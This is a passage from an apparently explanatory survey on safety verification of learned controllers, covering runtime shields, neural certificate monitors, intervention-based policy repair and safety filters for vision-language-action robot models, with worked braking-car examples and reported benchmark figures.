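For example, a verifier can prove that the policy that brakes at 42 metres is safe for approach speeds up to about 20.5 m/s. If only one approach in 200 is faster, the filter can stay off for the other 199. This saves the car little computation because its filter is a one-line formula, but it could save a lot for a drone that plans an escape route many times a second.

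An ordinary filter works with any network, which is why Wan and colleagues want to certify the filter separately. But a map of the regions where the filter may be off is valid only for the verified weights. Developers therefore have to verify the network again whenever they update it, and a certifier has to include the network in the safety case.

Verification can also come before training. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from simple controllers and then train a network under it:

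1. Generate a varied family of linear controllers with a standard design method, by randomly changing its costs and its model of the system.
2. Divide the run into short periods and search for a sequence of controllers, one for each period, that keeps the system safe.
3. Train the network with this sequence as its shield, and keep the shield when the network goes into use.

The shield allows the network to act if every state that could follow in the next step lies in the set verified for that moment or among the permitted starting states. Otherwise, the chosen linear controller acts.

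This method has no network to verify, so it fits poorly with the idea that verification examines a finished controller. The absence of a network also makes the calculation much easier. Under a linear controller, each step of a linear system multiplies the state by a matrix and adds noise, so the reachable set can be computed with matrix arithmetic. If one controller's reachable set lies inside another's, the search can drop the second controller. If the reachable set at a later step lies inside the set at an earlier step, the search can stop, because the system will not leave the sets it has already been through.

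When a reachable set overlaps the unsafe set, the method calculates an upper limit on the probability that the system is in the overlap. Suppose the overlap has a volume of 2 and the probability density is nowhere above 0.01. The probability of being unsafe at that step is then at most 2 per cent. Adding these limits over all the steps gives an upper limit on the probability of being unsafe at any point in the run.

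Xiong and Jagannathan report verifying systems with more than 800 dimensions, whereas proofs about neural networks in a closed loop usually cover only a few. But their method applies to linear systems with bounded noise, and its guarantee is probabilistic and may hold only for a fixed number of steps. They suggest approximating a nonlinear system with a linear one that changes over time and treating the error as noise. An engineer would then have to prove a bound on that error, which could be difficult for a robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

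### Checking a certificate along the path ahead

Henzinger and colleagues check a neural certificate while the machine is running, in the region it could enter next. Verifying the certificate in advance means checking states that the machine may never visit. At ten grid points per unit of length, covering one unit of volume in six state variables takes a million points, compared with ten for a path one unit long.

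Their monitor repeats three steps at regular intervals:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time.
3. Check the certificate's conditions in this region, and call the backup if any of them fails.

The set look-ahead time must be at least the time the backup needs plus two observation intervals. One interval passes while the monitor computes its answer, and the second passes before the next answer arrives, during which the first must remain valid. A car that needs 4 seconds to stop and observes its state every 0.1 seconds would need a look-ahead time of at least 4.2 seconds.

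The monitor uses the limits on the controller's actions but cannot predict which action the controller will take, so the region the car could reach can be large. Starting at 20 m/s, the car could travel anywhere between 40 and 102 metres in 4.2 seconds. Calling the backup whenever this region touches the unsafe set would cause constant false alarms, so the monitor first checks whether the certificate holds along the part of the safe set's edge that the car could reach.

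Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a decision every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to check their smallest certificate network and had not finished checking one with eight layers of 16 neurons after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. It also found faults in the certificate that the verifier could not finish checking. It found them in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead.

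The proof requires every check to finish before the next observation, so an average time is not enough. Checks take longest near the edge of the safe set, where the certificate has many pieces to examine and a late answer is most dangerous. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that the backup may not always react in time if the satellite is already close to leaving the set.

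This method does not fully fit the premise that verification covers every listed starting state. A certificate can be wrong in some regions and still pass if the satellite never goes near them. That makes some unverifiable certificates usable, but an operator may discover a fault halfway through a mission, when the only remedy is to abort. Henzinger and colleagues present the monitor as a complement to advance verification, which seems right.

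### Learning from interventions

Each intervention by a filter marks a state in which the policy's chosen action was unsafe, or at least not provably safe. Developers can use records of these interventions to improve the policy, but this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the weights stay fixed after training.

Hamilton and colleagues describe the Neural Simplex Architecture, a method that makes two training records from each intervention. One contains the backup's action and its real outcome. The other contains the rejected action, with an estimate of the reward and next state it would have produced. For the car at 40 metres, the first record would show that braking worked, and the second that holding the speed would have led into the losing set. Without this information, the learner comes to depend on the backup. The method currently works only with algorithms that reuse stored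 experience, and Hamilton and colleagues left testing it to future work.

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses interventions to repair a trained policy so that the backup takes over less often. The method looks for the smallest change to the policy that satisfies the safety constraints. ReachECO has a similar aim but starts from failed proofs, so it can find faults that no run has yet triggered. Interventions show only the faults that have come up in use, although those are also the ones that disrupt the machine's work.

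Henzinger and colleagues suggest improving a certificate in the same way, by adding the violations their monitor finds to the training data. This would continue the counterexample-guided loop during operation.

Every such update invalidates earlier proofs about the network. REVEL, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) present in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, avoids this by never verifying the network. It pairs the network with a symbolic policy, a short program simple enough to verify, and alternates between them:

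1. Use the verified symbolic policy as a shield for the network.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning under this shield.
3. Fit a new symbolic policy to imitate the improved combination, and accept it only if it can be proved safe.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy as the shield.

For the car, the first symbolic policy might brake whenever the gap is below v²/5. If the network learns to brake later and harder, the next policy might use v²/8, which is still provably safe and intervenes less, so the shield improves along with the network. The method requires a safe symbolic policy to start from, and the shield can improve only as far as a short program can imitate the network.

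### Judging a controller with or without its filter

Hamilton and colleagues evaluate their agents without the filter, whereas Zhang and colleagues always keep the filter on and test it together with the policy. Whether the filter is on during testing can reverse how set-ups rank. Of the eight set-ups in the table of docking results, the two with a barrier filter and no penalty had the highest success rates with the filter on and the lowest with it off.

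The argument for testing a policy and its safety filter together is that the machine will run both. A proof about the filter covers any action the policy proposes, so on this view it is not a design fault if the policy would crash without the filter. A policy that avoids every intervention by the filter may also perform worse without making the system safer.

The reason to test the policy alone is that the filter's model may be wrong. Suppose one policy always holds 20 m/s and relies on the filter to brake 40 metres from an obstacle. Another policy slows from the same speed at 3.4 m/s², starting 60 metres away. Both cars stop safely on a dry road. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the first car hits the obstacle, while the second stops without the filter. A dry-road test with the filter on would not reveal this difference unless it counted the filter's interventions.

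If engineers have proved that the filter works and measured the conditions it assumes, testing the policy and filter together is the right way to judge safety, and the number of interventions shows how much that safety depends on those assumptions. The policy's result without the filter matters more when the filter is a trained network without a proof, as in FAITH. The filter's mistakes may then be as hard to predict as the policy's, and a policy that has learned to rely on the filter may have no safety margin left when the filter makes a mistake.

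## Robot controllers too large to verify

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are networks, often with billions of parameters, that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motion. They are a hard test for the division by stage because the methods with the strongest guarantees need a written description of the system's state, its dynamics and its unsafe set. Most safeguards for the largest robot controllers are safety filters that are themselves trained networks, with no proof that they work.

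### From pixels and words to motion

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a typical VLA in *VLSA*. Encoders turn the images and the instruction into lists of numbers, further layers combine them, and a decoder outputs an action. For a robot arm, the action is seven numbers: three for the gripper's velocity, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. In their experiments, the VLA repeats this process 15 to 20 times a second.

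If the braking car ran on such a model, its input would be an image instead of a gap and a speed. To prove that it brakes in time from 20 m/s, an engineer would have to specify which images show an obstacle of any kind, in any light, less than 40 metres away. The engineer would also need a model of how each action changes the next image.

A robot's instructions add another difficulty because they change which actions are unsafe. Touching a mug is necessary when the robot has been told to fetch it, but unsafe when the robot is reaching past it for a plate.

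Many household accidents are also hard to express as distances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists spilling a liquid, destabilising a stack and putting a heavy item on a fragile surface. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, so the task has a losing set. But even with perfect information about every sweet, it would be extremely difficult to write down either the unsafe set or the dynamics of the soft bag.

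### Constrained fine-tuning

Constrained training needs only a way to count violations, so it is the easiest safety method to apply to vision-language-action models. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats fine-tuning as a constrained Markov decision process and solves it with the Lagrangian method. It starts from SPOC, a model trained by imitation in simulated homes, and adds 15 to 25 million steps of reinforcement learning. The simulator counts violations such as hitting an object that has gone out of view, knocking over fragile items next to the target, or touching a lit stove.

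The cost limit is 20 per cent of the cost incurred by FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes for task success alone. The limit is therefore relative to an unsafe robot, and a robot that meets it may still be less safe than a household would accept.

| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
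| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA cut safety violations by 84 per cent and slightly raised the success rate. This observed improvement does not guarantee safety, and on the hardest task the robot still had about eight violations per run.

The result also depends heavily on the training scenes. Training in single rooms without planted hazards raised the cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 5.0. When the researchers tested the fully trained model with different colours, lighting and materials, separately and all together, the cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the training limit of about 2.3. Zhang and colleagues call the effect limited, which is fair compared with FLaRe's cost of 12.4, but it shows that a limit met in training may not hold in a differently decorated home.

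The researchers also ran a pick-up task on a real two-armed robot and published videos but no failure rates. A separate pretrained network converted the camera images into object positions, so the test provides little evidence about how safely the model acts on real images.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that Lagrangian fine-tuning often leaves some violations or makes the robot overcautious. Their method trains a safety critic based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Training maximises reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and teaches recovery near unsafe states. On five benchmarks, they report 57 per cent lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. The critic learns from scores that a vision-language model gives to images, so people need not label them, but training omits any hazard that this model overlooks.

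A VLA can also be fine-tuned inside a learned simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a model that generates video of what would follow each action and predicts the risk of collision. Because the actions occur only in generated video, the VLA's mistakes cause no physical damage.

### What replaces a proof after training

The four control benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition have at most 203,000 parameters and six inputs. A VLA with one billion parameters is about 5,000 times as large as the largest of them, and the difference in the number of inputs is even greater. The two cameras on Nakamura and colleagues' robot, which runs a smaller kind of controller than a VLA, produce 393,216 numbers for every decision.

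The type of network also makes verification harder. VLAs are usually built on transformers, which use attention to weigh parts of the input against each other. Marzari and colleagues explain that attention breaks the piecewise linear structure that many verifiers rely on, and that transformers process histories of varying length. They list the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, as able to check whether a transformer's output is robust to small changes in its input, but not whether it meets a safety property.

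Even a much faster verifier would still need a specification of the unsafe images.

Developers use tests designed to provoke failures in place of a proof. In one stress test, Zhang and colleagues gave robots unfamiliar instructions and goals that they could almost never achieve. FLaRe's robot had an average cost of 71.7 per run, SPOC's 14.6 and SafeVLA's 2.2. SafeVLA's robot typically explored cautiously for a while and then stopped. The test is valuable because people will give household robots instructions that the robots can't carry out.

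The researchers also conclude, on weaker evidence, that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it completes the task. They found a correlation of −0.18 between safety cost and task success (p = 0.014) but dismissed it because they required a p-value below 0.01. It would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

Stress tests resemble red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a system fail. Both can find faults that ordinary runs would miss, but neither can show that no faults remain. Repeated random tests can at least bound the failure rate. Hu and colleagues' benchmark has 50 runs for each scenario. A robot that completed all 50 without a collision could still have a collision rate of up to about 6 per cent in that scenario, and this bound would not apply to a different kitchen.

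A robot can also pass a safety test by doing very little. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark that checks manipulation against written safety rules, tested VLAs without extra training on its tasks. In half to four-fifths of their apparently safe runs, the robot never engaged with an object it was meant to handle, so those runs do not show that it can handle the object safely.

### A barrier filter that relies on learned perception

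Hu and colleagues put a barrier-function filter, called AEGIS, around π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The filter leaves the VLA's weights unchanged and obtains its obstacle in several steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the image and names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
2. A second network finds that object in the image.
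3. Depth cameras turn this part of the image into a cloud of points in space. Software removes the farthest 20 per cent of the points as likely errors, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it.
4. The barrier function measures the distance between this ellipsoid and another around the gripper. If the proposed action would close the distance too fast, the filter applies the nearest action that meets the barrier condition.

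The last step takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2 per cent of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1 per cent for π0.5 alone to 68.9 per cent with the filter. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because avoiding collisions kept the robot from knocking over obstacles that then hid its target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, where the VLA may behave erratically. They also showed the filter avoiding obstacles in two tasks on a real arm, but gave no success rates.

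They also prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the first three steps are correct. The vision-language model has to name the right object, and the ellipsoid has to enclose it completely. The second condition can fail because some of the points discarded in processing may belong to the obstacle. Nearly a third of the simulated episodes still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to such perception errors. Others happen because the filter protects only the gripper, not the rest of the arm.

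In the car example, suppose a vision-language model labels a parked van as the most critical obstacle and overlooks a cyclist. The filter keeps d ≥ v²/10 for the van at all times, and the proof is correct, but the car may still hit the cyclist.

The filter therefore guarantees only that the gripper will not hit the named obstacle if the perception is right. To apply this guarantee to the real robot, an engineer has to measure how often the perception is right. If the first network names the right obstacle 95 per cent of the time, the second finds it 95 per cent of the time and the ellipsoid encloses it 90 per cent of the time, and these errors are independent, the theorem applies to only about 81 per cent of cases. As with a model fitted to recorded runs, the guarantee for the real robot is then only statistical.

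With the proof, engineers at least know which conditions to check, whereas other results are only observed. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a wrapper that moves the robot's arm back when risk is predicted, although this can't undo a spill. Across 24 simulated tasks, it reduced the average share of runs with hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9 to 5.7 per cent for the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, and from 8.3 to 3.6 per cent for π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely changed.

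### Filters in a learned latent space

Nakamura and colleagues do without a geometric description of the hazard. They use a world model, a network that turns camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how each action will change it. For the bag of Skittles, they built their filter as follows:

1. Train the world model on 1,300 recorded runs, including 1,000 with random motions and 150 in which sweets spilled.
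2. Label the images that show a spill, and train a classifier to recognise a spill from the latent.
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value, which is negative where a spill has become unavoidable. The same training produces a safety policy.
4. At runtime, predict the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If its value is too low, apply the safety policy's action instead.

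The hardware tests used a smaller imitation-trained controller, not a VLA. Nakamura and colleagues had deliberately trained it on unsafe lifts of a sealed bag. When the bag was open, the controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs lost only one sweet. The filter clearly reduced spills, but with so few runs, the true spill rate with it could be anywhere from about 8 to 55 per cent.

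The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The images were similar enough for the filter to recognise a bag, but the world model had probably not learned how the stiffer bags move. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value can all be wrong.

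Conformal calibration can add a statistical guarantee to a safety filter that gives each action a risk score and rejects those at or above a threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains how the calibration sets the threshold. Suppose an engineer has 199 unsafe actions that were not used in training and wants the filter to miss at most 5 per cent of unsafe actions. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest score among those 199 actions. The chance that a new unsafe action scores below it is at most 5 per cent, even if the network that computes the scores is poor.

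This bound applies to one unsafe action at a time, so it has the weakness Wan and colleagues point out. The more unsafe actions a VLA proposes, the more likely one is to get through. The new actions must also come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which is unlikely if the robot is handling a new kind of bag. The backup policy has to keep the robot safe after every rejection, too.

A poor latent makes the filter overcautious. At 20 m/s, the braking car can stop from 41 metres but not from 39. If the network produces the same latent for both gaps, the filter must treat them the same way and brake at 41 metres too. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latents and actions into cells, then calculating the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least that share of safe actions to block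 every recorded unsafe action. They also compared three filter designs at the same conformal level in a simulated navigation task. The one that rejected the fewest safe actions had its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels, instead of sharing the planner's.

The world model's predictions can also be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each predicted latent with the one computed from the next camera image. When recent errors are larger, the filter uses a wider range of latents and rates each action by the worst of them. The paper's guarantee is about how often this range covers the prediction error, so it does not by itself prove that the robot avoids harm. A hazard that the cameras don't show or the encoder discards would not register as an error.

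### Which hazards a filter can cover

The main argument for filtering VLAs is that a filter does not depend on the size of the policy. AEGIS needs only the seven numbers that π0.5 outputs, and Nakamura and colleagues used the same latent filter for a strong policy, a weak one and a human operator. A filter may also enforce a rule that the VLA would ignore. Tabbara and colleagues found that adding a safety constraint to the instruction can have little effect on the VLA's actions.

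A safety filter can come with a proof only if someone can describe the hazard geometrically. A barrier function to prevent collisions between a gripper and a milk carton is easy to write, but nobody has one for "don't spill the soup". Latent filters can cover such hazards, but they replace the proof with a learned estimate.

Tabbara and colleagues train one filter that takes the safety rule as text, so a user can change the rule without retraining. In simulated tasks such as stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations and transferred partly to unseen rules of the same kinds. Its version for camera images uses the encoder from the robot policy π0.5. If the filter protects π0.5 itself, both depend on this encoder and could miss the same object if the encoder's output omits it.

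A safety filter can work with a vision-language-action model (VLA) of any size, but if the filter uses another large network to recognise hazards, that network is also hard to verify. Some hazards can be handled without one. Sensors in a robot's joints measure the position and speed of its arm directly, so a conventional filter can keep the arm inside a fixed work area and below a speed limit without interpreting any images. Engineers can prove that the filter enforces these limits for any VLA, under the usual assumptions about the motors and sensors. The limits would protect a person standing outside the work area, but they wouldn't stop the arm from knocking over a glass of water inside it.
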